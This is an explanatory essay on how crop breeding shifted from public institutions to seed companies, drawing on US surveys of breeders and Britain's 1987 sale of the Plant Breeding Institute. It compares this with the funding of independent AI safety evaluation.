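# Who funds independent safety research once companies own the technology: crop breeding and AI

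## How crop breeding moved from public stations to seed companies

Plant breeders change a crop's inherited characteristics by crossing plants and choosing among the offspring. They use germplasm, meaning seed and other plant material, to develop new varieties, the distinct, named types of a crop that farmers buy or grow. Through the middle of the twentieth century, governments in the United States and Britain paid for a large part of this work at experiment stations and universities. Seed companies took over the most advanced breeding of the major crops, beginning with corn in the 1930s, followed by soybeans and cotton decades later.

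Companies that own a technology have little reason to fund public-interest research, whose benefits spread too widely for any one firm to profit from funding it. They may also be wary of independent testing, in which the product's maker does not choose the question, control the method or approve publication. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problems, and crop scientists have had several decades longer to deal with them.

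### The stages of breeding, and who did them

Suppose a wild grass resists a fungus that attacks wheat. In basic research, geneticists work out which genes matter and how plants inherit them. In germplasm improvement, breeders move those genes into a wheat healthy enough to use as a parent, though farmers would not want to grow it. In variety development, breeders cross this parent with good local wheat and select among the offspring until they have a finished variety. Traxler, Acquaye and colleagues (2005), in *Public Sector Plant Breeding Resources in the US*, counted American breeders under much the same three headings, plus a fourth for biotechnology.

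Every stage of crop breeding research is slow. For a self-pollinating crop such as wheat, the last stage alone takes a cross followed by five to seven generations of further breeding before the plants are uniform (Knudson and Ruttan, 1988). The earlier stages take even longer to affect farms. *The rise and fall of public sector plant breeding* (Thirtle, Bottomley and colleagues, 1998) linked British wheat yields to past research budgets and found that spending on variety breeding had its greatest effect on farms after about 15 years, and spending on basic research after 18 or 19.

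In 1930, public bodies did most of the crop breeding in the United States. An 1862 Act established the land-grant universities, state universities with a legal mandate to teach, research and advise on farming, and an 1887 Act added state experiment stations. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also collected and tested seed and, until 1924, gave it to farmers free. Private seed firms were mostly small family businesses with no money for research. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The Seed Industry in U.S. Agriculture*, they made their living by multiplying and selling varieties that public breeders had produced. By 1960, private firms paid for 40 percent of American research on corn breeding but only about 0.1 percent of research on soybean breeding.

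Britain divided the stages between institutions. The John Innes Institute did basic research and trained people who went on to work at the breeding stations. The Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge bred wheat, barley, oats and potatoes, while stations in Wales and Scotland concentrated on grasses, oats and potatoes. Public breeders always shared the British market. Private companies' wheats sold alongside the Cambridge ones between the wars, and by the late 1950s foreign wheats, mainly French, made up more than 90 percent of seed sales.

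The Cambridge institute's first major success was in barley, and Thirtle and colleagues attribute much of it to luck. The institute had bred high-yielding barleys in the 1930s, but they made poor malt and farmers ignored them. Then meat prices rose steeply relative to barley prices, farmers began feeding barley to livestock, and yield became what mattered. Cambridge barleys covered 69 percent of the barley area by 1960. The institute did not lead in wheat until the 1970s.

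### Saved seed and the hybrid solution

Wheat pollinates itself, so the grain a farmer harvests is also seed of the same variety. A company that sells a better wheat may therefore sell it to each farmer only once, and a rival can buy a sack and multiply it for sale. *Flowers of Invention* (Moscona, 2026) cites a 1982 survey in which American farmers sowed saved seed on more than 90 percent of their wheat land, compared with 5 percent of their corn land.

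Corn differs because its male and female flowers grow on separate parts of the plant, which lets a breeder control the cross. To make a hybrid, the breeder first pollinates each plant with its own pollen for many generations, until the plants carry two identical copies of each gene. These inbred lines are weak, but crossing two well-chosen ones gives a first generation that is uniform and much more vigorous than either parent.

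The vigour does not last into the next generation, because a hybrid's offspring rarely have the same genetic makeup. If one inbred parent has two copies of version A of a gene and the other has two copies of version a, every hybrid plant is Aa. When hybrids pollinate each other, a quarter of the offspring are AA, a quarter are aa and only half are Aa. With 26 such genes, in Moscona's illustration, the chance that a seed matches the hybrid at all of them is one half to the 26th power, or about 1 in 67 million. A competitor also cannot copy the hybrid without its parent lines, and inspecting the seed does not reveal them.

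So farmers had to buy new seed every year, and seed companies could charge a high price for it. Lewontin (1986) calculated how high in *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*. Say a farmer harvests 40 bushels an acre and would lose a fifth of that, 8 bushels, by replanting the hybrid's own grain. A bushel of seed sows 7 acres, so planting a bushel of saved seed would reduce the harvest by 56 bushels. The farmer is therefore better off buying new seed at anything up to 56 times the price of grain, whatever the seed costs to produce. By 1960 hybrids covered 95 percent of American corn land.

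Public money had paid for much of the groundwork. Henry A. Wallace, who founded the seed company Pioneer in 1926, made his first commercial hybrid from one line bred at the Connecticut experiment station and another from the head of the federal corn programme. Lewontin, a geneticist writing as a Marxist critic, argued that breeders had preferred hybrids to ordinary selection because hybrids turned seed into something farmers had to buy. He did show that the commercial advantage was openly acknowledged. Two pioneers of hybrid corn wrote that a seedsman could at last "gain the full benefit" of a new plant.

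His claim that hybridity itself added little yield is harder to settle, though the commercial effect is clear either way. Wheat, which had no hybrids, improved faster than corn between 1937 and 1945. But the historian Curry (2022) reports in *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* the usual estimate that better hybrids account for about half of the doubling in corn yields up to 1960.

Hybrid corn also changed what public breeders did. Curry describes how the corn companies, once they had grown large, successfully argued that public programmes competed unfairly when they released finished varieties. The sociologist Jack Kloppenburg sees this as subordination, because public breeders ended up improving germplasm that companies then turned into products. A more favourable reading is that public scientists gave up work that others now did and kept doing work that others neglected. On either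 reading, the public side lost control of the varieties that farmers planted.

### Patents for the other crops

Wheat, soybeans and cotton mostly lacked this biological protection, so their breeders sought legal protection. These plants carry both sexes in one flower, which makes crossing them laborious, and in the 2010s hybrids still made up only about 0.2 percent of the world's wheat area.

American patent law had long treated plants as products of nature. The Plant Patent Act of 1930 made an exception only for plants that growers propagate without seed, such as those grown from cuttings. In December 1970 Congress passed the Plant Variety Protection Act, which gave the breeder of a new seed-grown variety the exclusive right to market it for nearly two decades. The right was weak because farmers could still save the seed and other breeders could use it to develop new varieties.

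Breeders gained stronger rights through the courts and the Patent Office. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an inventor could patent a bacterium engineered to break down crude oil. The Patent Office refused ordinary patents on plants until 1985, when its appeals board reversed that position in *Ex parte Hibberd*. Breeders could now seek utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers machines and chemicals, which had no exemption for farmers or researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Plants, Patents, and Seed Innovation in the Agricultural Industry* explains that in *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred* (2001) the Supreme Court confirmed that a plant could have a utility patent even where the 1970 Act also applied.

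Moscona tested whether these rights drew in private money. Hybrid crops already had some protection, so the 1985 ruling should have mattered most for crops whose flowers make hybrids difficult. Moscona compared the two groups before and after the ruling. Over the next ten years, releases of new varieties in the newly protected crops rose by 119 percent relative to the others, and yields rose by 11 percent. Private research spending also rose, while public spending did not change significantly.

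That last result is evidence against the idea that patents on a crop by themselves drove public money out of it. But the data on private spending cover only projects that also received some public money, and a comparison between crops cannot detect a decline in public breeding that affected all crops equally.

The effect of the 1970 Act is more disputed. The USDA Economic Research Service partly credits it for the rise in the private share of soybean research spending, from 6 percent in 1970 to 24 percent in 1984, a year before breeders could get utility patents on plants. Moscona found, based on the response of share prices, that certificates under the Act were worth little to the companies that held them.

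### Engineered traits

Genetic engineering gave companies a new thing to own, the genetically modified trait, which is a characteristic that scientists give a plant by inserting a gene directly, often from another species. Two kinds of trait made up nearly all the early market. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt crops make an insect-killing protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which protects corn against the European corn borer and cotton against bollworms. Both spread fast after 1996. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans went from 17 percent of the American soybean area in 1997 to 81 percent in 2003.

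Breeders can put one inserted gene into many varieties, so a patent on the gene lets its owner control its use in all of them. A university could still breed an excellent soybean, but it could not offer the trait most farmers wanted without the owner's permission. Monsanto, the largest producer of herbicide-tolerant soybeans, also required buyers to accept a contract that forbade saving seed. Soybean farmers then had to buy new seed each year, as corn farmers already did because seed saved from hybrids yields poorly.

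The industry was consolidating at the same time. *Intellectual Property and Consolidation in the Seed Industry* (Howard 2015) describes how agrochemical companies moved into seed in the 1980s as their own markets tightened. By 1997 four firms sold 69 percent of American corn seed, and Pioneer alone sold 42 percent.

### Research that no firm can sell

Hybrids and patents give firms an incentive to develop products they can sell, but much less incentive to produce knowledge that anyone can use once it exists. Economists call such knowledge a public good because one person's use doesn't leave less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who did not pay.

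In a hypothetical example, $10 million of research would reveal a better way to manage a soybean disease, worth $1 an acre on 60 million acres, or $60 million. A seed company that supplies a fifth of those acres would see its customers gain $12 million. If it could recover a quarter of that through seed sales, it would get back $3 million and lose $7 million. It therefore does not do the research, although the country would gain six dollars for every dollar spent. All the seed companies together would recover $15 million and could afford to share the cost, but each does better if the others pay.

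Delay reduces the value of both amounts. If the benefits arrive after 18 years and investors discount future money at 10 percent a year, the $60 million is worth just under $11 million today, which still covers the cost. The company's $3 million is worth about half a million.

Most American estimates put the return on plant breeding research above 30 percent a year, which suggests that the research was underfunded. Thirtle and colleagues caution that the early estimates for British farm research, 70 to 100 percent, came from short runs of data. Longer runs put the return at about 18 percent, which is still good but is weaker evidence of underfunding. *Public Sector Plant Breeding in a Privatizing World* (Heisey, Srinivasan and Thirtle, 2001) identifies environmental suitability and nutrition as traits that private programmes may under-research.

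By 1970 much of the American corn crop shared a genetic feature that made the plants' pollen sterile. This feature made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but, as Curry notes, had no other advantage. It also made the plants vulnerable to Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that destroyed more than a billion dollars' worth of corn that year. Farmers who bought different brands had no way of knowing that they were planting nearly the same thing. A study of the crop's uniformity would have been valuable to all of them, but for a seed company the most likely result was losing a cheaper way to make seed.

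Much AI safety research is like this. How a model fails, or how someone might misuse it, matters to many people who will never pay to find out, and the answer may reduce the developer's sales. A few companies, the frontier developers, build the most capable models and decide who may examine them. An outside evaluator, a person or body that tests a model but isn't part of the company that built it, therefore needs funding that doesn't come from the product's sales, and access that the company can refuse. University scientists who wanted to study engineered seed have needed the same two things since the late 1990s.

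## Public breeding in the United States after companies took over corn and soybeans

Independent crop research needs breeders who do not work for seed companies. Kenneth Frey, an agronomist at Iowa State University, made the first comprehensive count of American plant breeders in 1994. He sent a questionnaire to 690 seed companies, the 50 state experiment stations and some smaller public bodies. He got figures for the USDA's research service from its staff. Every state station and 584 of the companies replied. Frey asked for staffing in scientist-years, each equal to one year of full-time work by one scientist, so a professor who spent half the year breeding wheat and half teaching counted as 0.5.

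The USDA Economic Research Service reports a total of 2,241 scientist-years: 1,499 in companies, 529 at the state stations and 213 at the USDA. Between 1990 and 1994, the stations lost 12.5 scientist-years and companies gained 160. The larger public losses came later. Companies had reached two-thirds of the total mostly by growing, from about 700 scientist-years in 1982.

### What later surveys counted

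Traxler and colleagues repeated the count for 2001. They found 420 breeders at the state stations, 108 (21 percent) fewer than in 1994. The USDA's research service had added 41 over the same years, so the combined total fell 10 percent. They could not give a total for companies. They had mailed 401 questionnaires, but 69 came back undelivered and only 162 firms confirmed that they bred plants. The researchers suspected that firms had become more secretive and that new owners were reluctant to answer.

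Even the public figures are not strictly comparable. Frey told respondents to leave out basic molecular biology, but the 2001 questionnaire had a separate column for biotechnology, so it is unclear which of the 2001 columns match Frey's total. If the 2001 count includes people Frey would have left out, the stations lost more than a fifth of their breeders.

In 2013 Thomas Carter and colleagues surveyed department heads at land-grant universities, who reported 31 percent fewer programmes developing new varieties than 20 years earlier. *Cultivar Development in the U.S. Public Sector* (Shelton and Tracy, 2017) compared this with the 1994 and 2001 results and concluded that the decline was speeding up. The figures do not support that conclusion, because a loss of 21 percent in seven years is a little over 3 percent a year, while a loss of 31 percent in 20 years is under 2 percent a year. The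 results also cannot be joined into one series, because the earlier surveys counted breeders and the 2013 survey counted programmes, which may employ one breeder or several.

*Examination of Plant Breeding at U.S. Academic Institutions and Private Companies* (Sylak-Glassman, Clavin and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 survey for the White House science office, which approached 106 departments at 89 institutions and received 82 completed forms. It reports that soybean breeding at the state stations fell from 45 scientist-years in 1994 to 43.3 in 2001 and 20.5 in 2015. Soybean fell most sharply of the three crops reported here. Over the same years, corn went from 27.1 to 29.2 to 21.5, and wheat from 64.5 to 54.7 to 56.

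Much of the fall in public soybean breeding may be an artefact, because Sylak-Glassman and colleagues asked only about developing finished varieties, while the 1994 figure of 45 covers every stage of breeding. Frey's data show that companies devoted 81 percent of their 101 soybean scientist-years, or about 82, to finished varieties in 1994. Traxler (1999), in *Balancing Basic, Genetic Enhancement and Cultivar Development Research*, calculated that this was 79 percent of all such work, which leaves about 22 scientist-years for the public sector. By this rough estimate, public work on finished soybean varieties hardly changed in two decades.

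That correction probably goes too far. The 2015 question was about variety development, but its definition of a scientist-year also covered the other stages of breeding, so some department heads may have counted all their breeding work. The same arithmetic gives about 10 public scientist-years in 1994 for developing varieties of corn and the other hybrid cereals together, yet in 2015 the heads reported 21.5 for corn alone. The true soybean loss is somewhere between almost nothing and half. The comparison between crops is more reliable because the heads answered the same question about each one. Wheat held up much better than soybeans.

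Respondents at 22 institutions with state agricultural experiment stations told Sylak-Glassman and colleagues that they had stopped at least one variety programme in the previous ten years. When asked about total effort on varieties, 55 percent of respondents at such institutions reported a decrease and 21 percent reported an increase.

Shelton and Tracy surveyed 380 breeders in 2015, received 229 replies and used the 192 from breeders who released finished varieties. Of these, 55 percent had worked in the public sector for 21 years or more, and 6 percent for five years or less. If everyone served 35 years and hiring were constant, the shares would be about 40 percent and 17 percent, so recent hiring appears to have been low. Some of the difference comes from the sample, though, because a variety can take a decade to finish and a new breeder may not yet have released one. Of the 192, 43 percent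 expected their institution to replace them when they left.

By 2018 many programmes were small and close to losing their leaders. *Plant breeding capacity in U.S. public institutions* (Coe, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports a median operating budget of $150,000 a year among 278 surveyed programmes in 44 states. *Decline in plant breeding programs could impact food security* (Weybright, 2020) reports that people over 50 led 62 percent of the programmes. Respondents estimated that programme leaders' time had fallen by 21.4 percent in five years and technical staff's by 17.7 percent. They were relying on memory and had an interest in more funding, so they may have exaggerated the fall. But the survey also misses the losses from programmes that had already closed.

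### Why companies took corn before wheat

According to the USDA Economic Research Service's breakdown of the 1994 count, companies did nearly all corn breeding and less than half of wheat breeding.

| Crop | Public scientist-years | Private scientist-years | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 35 | 510 | 94% |
| Cotton | 31 | 103 | 77% |
| Soybeans | 55 | 101 | 65% |
| Wheat | 76 | 54 | 41% |

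Hybrids explain most of the difference. Corn farmers bought seed every year for a very large area, and companies spent part of the profit on breeding, which gave farmers a reason to keep buying. Traxler calculated that companies had 6.4 breeders per million acres of hybrid cereals in 1994, compared with 1.4 for soybeans and 1.4 for cereals such as wheat, whose seed farmers can save. Public corn hybrids disappeared in the 1940s, and public inbred lines were gone by the 1970s.

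Soybeans shifted from public to private seed later and faster than corn did. Shelton and Tracy cite figures showing that seed from public breeders covered 70 percent of American soybean land in 1980, and that private seed covered 70 to 90 percent by 1997.

Wheat companies had weaker protection. Hayes, Lence and Goggi (2009), in *Impact of Intellectual Property Rights in the Seed Sector*, point out that a breeder who enforces what rights it has over American wheat must pay the legal costs and accept damage to its reputation. Alston and Venner found that private varieties rose from 3 to 30 percent of American wheat land after the 1970 plant variety law, but that private investment in wheat breeding does not appear to have increased and the law did not raise yields. Public spending on wheat improvement seems to have gone up.

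The public share of breeding depends on government choices as well as a crop's biology. Heisey and colleagues report that companies dominate corn breeding throughout the industrialised world, while the public share of wheat breeding differs widely among Western Europe, Canada, Australia and even regions of the United States. Britain sold its leading wheat-breeding institute, while farmers in some countries fund shared breeding research through a compulsory levy on crop sales.

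Stronger protection brought in more company breeders but did not much change the work each one did. In 1994, 79 percent of private breeders worked on finished varieties, 11 percent on improving germplasm and 10 percent on basic breeding research. The share working on finished varieties was 81 percent in soybeans and 82 percent in both hybrid and non-hybrid cereals. But there were so many private breeders that the 10 percent doing basic research made up 38 percent of all basic breeding researchers in the country. In hybrid cereals, private breeders made up 74 percent of basic researchers.

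Companies may take over wheat breeding too. In 2015, at least five companies were developing wheat varieties, and department heads told Sylak-Glassman and colleagues that competitive hybrid wheat could displace public breeders, as hybrid corn had. At the time, more public breeders worked on wheat than on any other crop.

### Public and private spending

Public spending on breeding rose when companies first entered the field. In 1984 dollars, public spending on corn breeding rose from $16.5 million in 1960 to $36.8 million in 1984, while company spending rose from $11 million to $59.2 million. Public spending on soybean breeding rose from $9.8 million to $41.9 million over the same years. The public share shrank because company spending grew even faster.

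Public spending on crop breeding began to fall in the 1990s. The USDA Economic Research Service has no exact series for public breeding across all crops, so it uses public spending on crops' "biological efficiency", which covers breeding and the underlying genetics. In 1996 dollars, this spending rose from $228 million in 1960 to $326 million in 1991, then fell to $267 million by 1996. Private spending on breeding was $40 million in 1960, matched public spending in 1987 and reached $554 million in 1996.

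Funding for farm research as a whole, which includes machinery, chemicals and food processing, shifted less sharply toward companies. Between 1960 and 1996, public spending roughly doubled after inflation, to $3.1 billion, and private spending more than tripled, to $4.5 billion. Companies outspent government in every year from 1982. Shelton and Tracy report that USDA research funding fell by 16 percent between 2005 and 2012. In 2012 the President's council of science advisers asked for an increase of $700 million a year.

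Public breeders now draw their funding from several sources. On average, respondents to Shelton and Tracy's survey received 24 percent of their funding from their employer, 18 percent from farmer levies (known as check-offs), 14 percent from USDA competitive grants, and about 12 percent each from royalties and private industry. Most of the rest was federal money distributed to the states by formula.

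A quarter of breeders also said that industry money affected the focus of their work "quite a bit" or "a great deal", and 40 percent said the same of grants. Competitive public money therefore doesn't guarantee that breeders choose their questions freely, and it also runs out too soon. Kate Evans, who led the 2018 survey team, told Weybright that "you can't do anything in plant breeding in three years".

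### Whether public science moved upstream

USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Research and Development* (1996) makes a reasonable argument that these changes matter little, because public bodies can concentrate on fundamental research as companies become able to do more applied research. On this view, a public breeder who stops releasing corn hybrids and starts studying corn genetics has moved to an earlier stage of research, which companies have less reason to fund.

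Estimates of returns give the argument some support. The economists Huffman and Evenson estimated that public crop research between 1950 and 1982 returned 62 percent a year if it was fundamental and 45 percent if it was applied. A 45 percent return means the country benefited as much as if the money had earned 45 percent interest. So moving a breeder from developing varieties to fundamental research should have been a gain, though the estimates stop in 1982, before companies took over soybeans.

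Applied research was still a very good investment. Shelton and Tracy cite Evenson's review of more than 200 studies from many countries, in which the median return on applied public farm research was 49 percent. US Treasury bonds have historically paid 3 or 4 percent. Some of the studies' estimates are surely too high, but even the 18 percent that Thirtle and colleagues estimated for British farm research is well above the return on bonds.

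The country gains if a variety breeder moves to fundamental research, but loses if the breeder retires and is not replaced. Corn best fits the first case. Public bodies left the breeding of finished hybrids to companies but kept the national seed collection and some basic research, and corn yields kept rising. The USDA's staff also grew between 1994 and 2001, and 27 of the added scientist-years went to cereals.

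The evidence from the state stations points mostly to loss. They lost 108 breeders while the USDA added 41. In 2001 finished varieties were still the largest area of the stations' work, and improving germplasm was the smallest. When Sylak-Glassman and colleagues asked departments why they had stopped variety programmes, they cited a lack of funding 16 times, retirements 10 times, and companies taking over the job only twice. Departments would have given that last reason more often if they had planned a move to earlier-stage research, although company competition may have been one reason the funding declined.

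Competition from companies does seem to affect public breeding. In *Economic Incentives And Resource Allocation In U.S. Public And Private Plant Breeding*, Fuglie and Walker (2001) found that public breeding of a crop declines as private breeding of it rises. They found that market size, the ease of improving the crop and political influence also affect how much public breeding it gets. The effect of political influence suggests that public bodies were not simply filling the gaps that companies left.

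Traxler noted that companies were also doing upstream research that would have passed for exotic basic science in 1990, apparently because a lead of two or three years over competitors was worth paying for. But a company that pays for a head start has good reason to keep the results to itself. Heisey and colleagues see greater sharing of information as one of the benefits of public breeding, and this holds even on subjects that companies already study.

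### Neglected crops, regions and students

Company dominance does not seem to explain all the cuts in public breeding. The stations halved their work on tomatoes, peppers and similar vegetables between 1994 and 2001, when companies already did 78 percent of that breeding. But public bodies also cut their work on forage crops, which farmers grow to feed livestock, by a quarter over the same seven years, even though they had done 58 percent of that breeding in 1994.

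The closures that department heads reported in 2015 were similarly mixed. Soybeans and forages came up most often, with five mentions each, followed by oats and by ornamental plants and turf, with four each. Soybeans had many company breeders but oats did not, and the USDA Economic Research Service had described public bodies as the main source of new oat varieties. The stations reported more work on apples, cherries, grapes and strawberries than in 2001. Breeders of fruit and ornamental plants usually take out plant patents, which can earn royalties, so public effort may have followed available money as much as need.

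DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Publicly Funded Plant Breeding Provides Invaluable Research* (2023) describes Texas as one of the only states that still breeds public corn hybrids for farmers. Seth Murray, the corn breeder at Texas A&M University, said that the large companies weren't necessarily dealing with the state's difficult growing conditions or with aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in grain. A levy on Texas corn helps pay for the breeding. Most other states have no such programme, and local problems there have to wait if they are too small to interest a national seed company.

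Shelton and Tracy make a similar point about the Corn Belt, where many private breeders work on corn and soybeans but few public breeders release cover crops or perennials. Their evidence, the small number of replies from the region, is suggestive at best.

*Disease Resistance of Wheat Varieties* (2011) compared the resistance rankings of wheats in Kansas and Texas and found that private varieties were as resistant as public ones, or more so. Some critics of private breeding had claimed that company wheats would be more prone to disease. The finding makes sense because farmers will pay for wheat that stays healthy. However, the rankings cover finished varieties, so they don't show who bred the resistance into the parents. Companies are more likely to neglect breeding when the benefit goes to people other than the seed buyer, or when there are too few buyers.

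Companies themselves would feel the loss of public breeding programmes, because universities train plant breeders by having them work in these programmes. Science Societies, which publishes for American crop scientists, reported after the 2018 survey that posts for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were typically the most at risk. Most of the department heads whom Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed said that their doctoral graduates went mainly to industry. New breeders with doctorates started at about $95,000 in industry, compared with $81,000 at universities with state stations.

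It is less clear whether a shortage has resulted. Six companies somewhat agreed that they had enough qualified applicants for entry-level breeding jobs, seven somewhat disagreed and one strongly disagreed. Some department heads said that student interest had grown. One of those interviewed wondered whether universities should keep variety programmes mainly to teach, now that companies could outcompete them in the market. The companies that hire the graduates would benefit most directly, but private industry supplied only 8 percent of the funding of departments at universities with state stations.

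## Britain's sale of the Plant Breeding Institute

American public breeders lost ground over decades as companies grew. In Britain, public wheat breeders still dominated the market in 1987, when the government sold the Plant Breeding Institute to Unilever, a maker of food and household goods.

Cambridge University founded the Plant Breeding Institute in 1912 to apply Mendel's laws of inheritance to crops. Its first director, Roland Biffen, had already bred a Russian wheat's resistance to yellow rust, a fungal disease, into an English variety called Little Joss. In 1948 the government moved the institute from the university to the Agricultural Research Council, which funded public farm science. Brown (2011), a former senior member of staff, writes in *History of the Plant Breeding Institute, Trumpington* that the institute then gave its findings and breeding material to anyone who asked, including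 companies that later competed with it.

Foreign wheats led the British market until the institute released Maris Widgeon in 1963 and Maris Huntsman a few years later. According to Thirtle and colleagues, its varieties made up more than half of winter wheat seed sales by 1974 and 92 percent in 1985. They had to earn that share, because few varieties sold well without a place on the Recommended List, which ranks varieties using independent trials that farmers now fund through a levy.

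A separate state company, the National Seed Development Organisation (NSDO), sold the seed. According to Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament, public stations gave the NSDO their new varieties free, and ministers told it to earn the best return it could without competing unfairly. One MP complained about state intervention in the seed trade. John Mackie, the minister who defended the new company, later became Lord John-Mackie and led the opposition to its sale.

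The institute's plant breeding was profitable because British farmers bought about 80 percent of their wheat and barley seed new each year, whereas most American wheat growers sowed saved seed. The 80 percent figure comes from *Crop Improvement* (1987), a lecture by Peter Day, who had just left after eight years as the institute's director. Thirtle and colleagues cite figures from the time of the sale of £2.8 million a year for the cost of the institute's plant breeding and £5.76 million for the income from its varieties, after marketing and administration costs. But the income went to the Treasury, and government grants funded the institute.

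### What the government sold

In 1984 the government considered selling only the NSDO. Day recalls that the government soon realised a seed company without new varieties would steadily lose value, so in November 1985 it added the institute's breeding programmes to the sale. The merchant bank Lazard Brothers offered the package to buyers in May 1987. Hansard (1987) lists the food group Booker, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and Unilever as the shortlisted companies. Unilever won with a bid of £66 million and took over at the end of September.

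Hansard (1987) also sets out how the government divided the institute:

| Part | New owner |
|---|---|
| Wheat, barley, potato and field bean breeding | Unilever |
| Some chemistry, pathology, physiology, statistics and computing | Unilever |
| The site and buildings at Trumpington, near Cambridge | Unilever |
| All shares in the NSDO | Unilever |
| Plant science, including molecular genetics and the study of chromosomes | A new public institute, based in Norwich |
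| Oilseed rape breeding | Agricultural Genetics Company, which would pay the research council a return on new varieties |

The government had to give up most of the money from the sale. Thirtle and colleagues report that after the sale, the Charity Commission ruled that the institute was legally a charitable trust, and the government had to pay £38.85 million to its governing body. The sale was meant to shrink public research, but this money built and equipped the Norwich laboratory and paid for 25 more scientists. The Charity Commission's *John Innes Centre* entry still lists "The Plant Breeding Institute" as a previous name of the Norwich charity.

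The government netted about £27 million from the sale, which included the land. Breeding had been earning nearly £3 million a year more than it cost, so the Treasury received about nine years' worth of the surplus it gave up. That surplus might not have lasted, though, because the government had been cutting the institute's budget.

### The government's case

Ministers gave several reasons for the sale. Lord Belstead, an agriculture minister, said that nobody knew what the institute's applied breeding cost, because the NSDO paid nothing for the varieties it received (Hansard, 1985). By 1987 the bankers had worked out a figure, so this was no longer a reason to sell. George Walden, a junior education minister, told the Commons that a single company could make receipts from seed sales "available directly to finance further breeding work" (Hansard).

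The institute had proposed something similar without a change of owner. It asked to use the NSDO's receipts to pay for its own research, but Walden answered that a private company would be better placed to take commercial decisions (Hansard, 1986). The Earl of Dundee gave a fuller reply in the Lords the next year. He said that the NSDO's profits were unlikely to provide enough long-term investment, and that taxpayers should not pay to breed finished cereal varieties when companies were already doing so (Hansard, 1987).

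Walden's point about receipts was a good argument for letting the breeders keep the money they earned, which did not require a sale. The stronger argument for selling was that a private owner could protect breeding from public spending cuts. About 600 people across the public farm research service had lost their jobs in 1984 and 1985. The institute had stopped breeding forage maize, red clover, lucerne and durum wheat, and it closed its sugar beet department in 1986. Day says the breeders themselves saw a sale as their likeliest source of new investment, although they worried about losing the scientists "down the corridor".

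The Treasury probably would not have left a self-funding public institute alone, either. In Hansard (1987), Lord Carter, an agricultural consultant, complained that the more money the farming industry raised for research, the more the Treasury cut.

Private breeders had objected for years that taxes paid for their main competitor. They wanted Britain to copy the Netherlands, where state breeders passed promising lines to companies instead of releasing finished varieties. The institute's breeders answered that selling to farmers was the best test of their ideas, and that regular contact with farmers, millers and maltsters guided their work. American corn companies had made the same complaint about public breeders and got what they wanted.

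### Objections at the time

The most serious objection was that the sale would separate breeders from the scientists whose work they used. Lord Walston, a farmer who had once been a research bacteriologist, told the Lords in 1985 that nobody could separate the institute's basic research from its applied research. Day explained that distance would matter because molecular biologists and breeders use different vocabularies, work to different timescales and read different journals, so somebody has to carry results between them.

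In one of the institute's last successes before the sale, Peter Payne identified the proteins in wheat grain that make good bread, and the institute's scientists worked out how the plants inherit them. The wheat breeder John Bingham and colleagues could then choose parents with complementary proteins and test the offspring for the right combination. The resulting bread wheats won the institute a Queen's Award in 1987.

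Some also worried that a chemical company might favour varieties that responded to its chemicals over ones that resisted disease. When Lord Mackie of Benshie raised this, the minister called it "rather hypothetical" (Hansard, 1986). Others feared that a private owner would restrict access to the results, especially for poor countries. Some restrictions already existed under public ownership. In 1983 the research council signed an agreement with the Agricultural Genetics Company to commercialise biotechnology from six institutes, and Day says its confidentiality rules irritated scientists who were used to sharing their material.

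The institute also lost staff because of the uncertainty. Over three years, 64 of about 250 people left, half of them through redundancy or early retirement, while 54 joined, mostly on short contracts. Day thought the decision to sell was a mistake and resigned for a post in the United States. But he thought that new links between companies and public scientists could eventually do the job as well, and Stewart reports in *Sale of Lab To Unilever Endorsed* that Day approved of Unilever as the buyer.

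### How research became higher yields

Thirtle and colleagues built a model of how research spending reached farmers' fields. It has three equations:

1. The John Innes Institute's scientific publications depend on its spending and on its earlier publications.
2. The yields of new wheats in trial plots depend on those publications, on the Plant Breeding Institute's own spending and on fertiliser.
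3. Yields on farms depend on trial yields, fertiliser and patents on farm chemicals.

The researchers removed the effect of weather from both sets of yields and estimated the equations on data from 1953 to 1987.

Each equation gives the percentage change in a result that follows from a 1 percent change in a cause, so the effects can be multiplied. If the Plant Breeding Institute had spent 10 percent more, trial yields would have risen by about 1.1 percent, starting nine years later. Farm yields rose by about 0.74 percent for each 1 percent rise in trial yields, so they would have risen by about 0.8 percent, or 48 kilograms a hectare on a crop of 6 tonnes a hectare. The figure of 0.74 is plausible because the institute's wheats had a little over 70 percent of the market from the mid-1970s, and its research could not directly raise yields on land sown with other varieties.

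From these effects the researchers calculated a return of 22 to 24 percent a year on the institute's spending, even when they compared the benefits from wheat alone with its whole budget. A simpler method, which counted only the institute's advantage over rival wheats, about 0.1 tonnes a hectare, gave 14 percent. The lower figure is safer, because farmers would have sown other good varieties if the institute had not existed. The return to basic research at John Innes was at least 17 percent.

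The model also helps explain why the institute did so well in wheat. Its lucky success with barley helped it win larger budgets, much of which went into wheat. Its share of the wheat market followed its spending with a delay of about 19 years. This link held up when the researchers tested whether it appeared only because both series rose for decades.

Thirtle and colleagues did not conclude that the government should have kept the institute. A 1964 law let breeders collect royalties on their varieties, so by the 1980s wheat breeding could pay for itself and the usual case for public funding was weaker. This reasoning is convincing for finished varieties but not for the earlier stages of breeding.

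### From Unilever to Monsanto

The business did well at first. Unilever renamed it Plant Breeding International Cambridge and hired 25 biotechnologists to replace the scientists who had stayed in the public sector. It bred a successful wheat called Consort, and in 1995 varieties from the institute and its successor still had about 64 percent of the market. Other British companies had about 30 percent, almost all of it from two wheats from Zeneca, the former seed business of ICI. Farmers Weekly's *Unilever to sell PBI Cambridge* (1998) reported that the company had just over 300 staff, sales of £16 million and the leading position in European winter wheat.

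Unilever put PBI up for sale that year, saying PBI needed access to the research of a global plant science company. Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto tipped to buy PBI* (1998) reports that it might sell for hundreds of millions of pounds, because companies developing genetically modified crops wanted the best existing varieties to work with. Monsanto bought PBI and, according to Brown, gradually reduced its work, sold the last remaining crop to a French cooperative and sold the site to developers.

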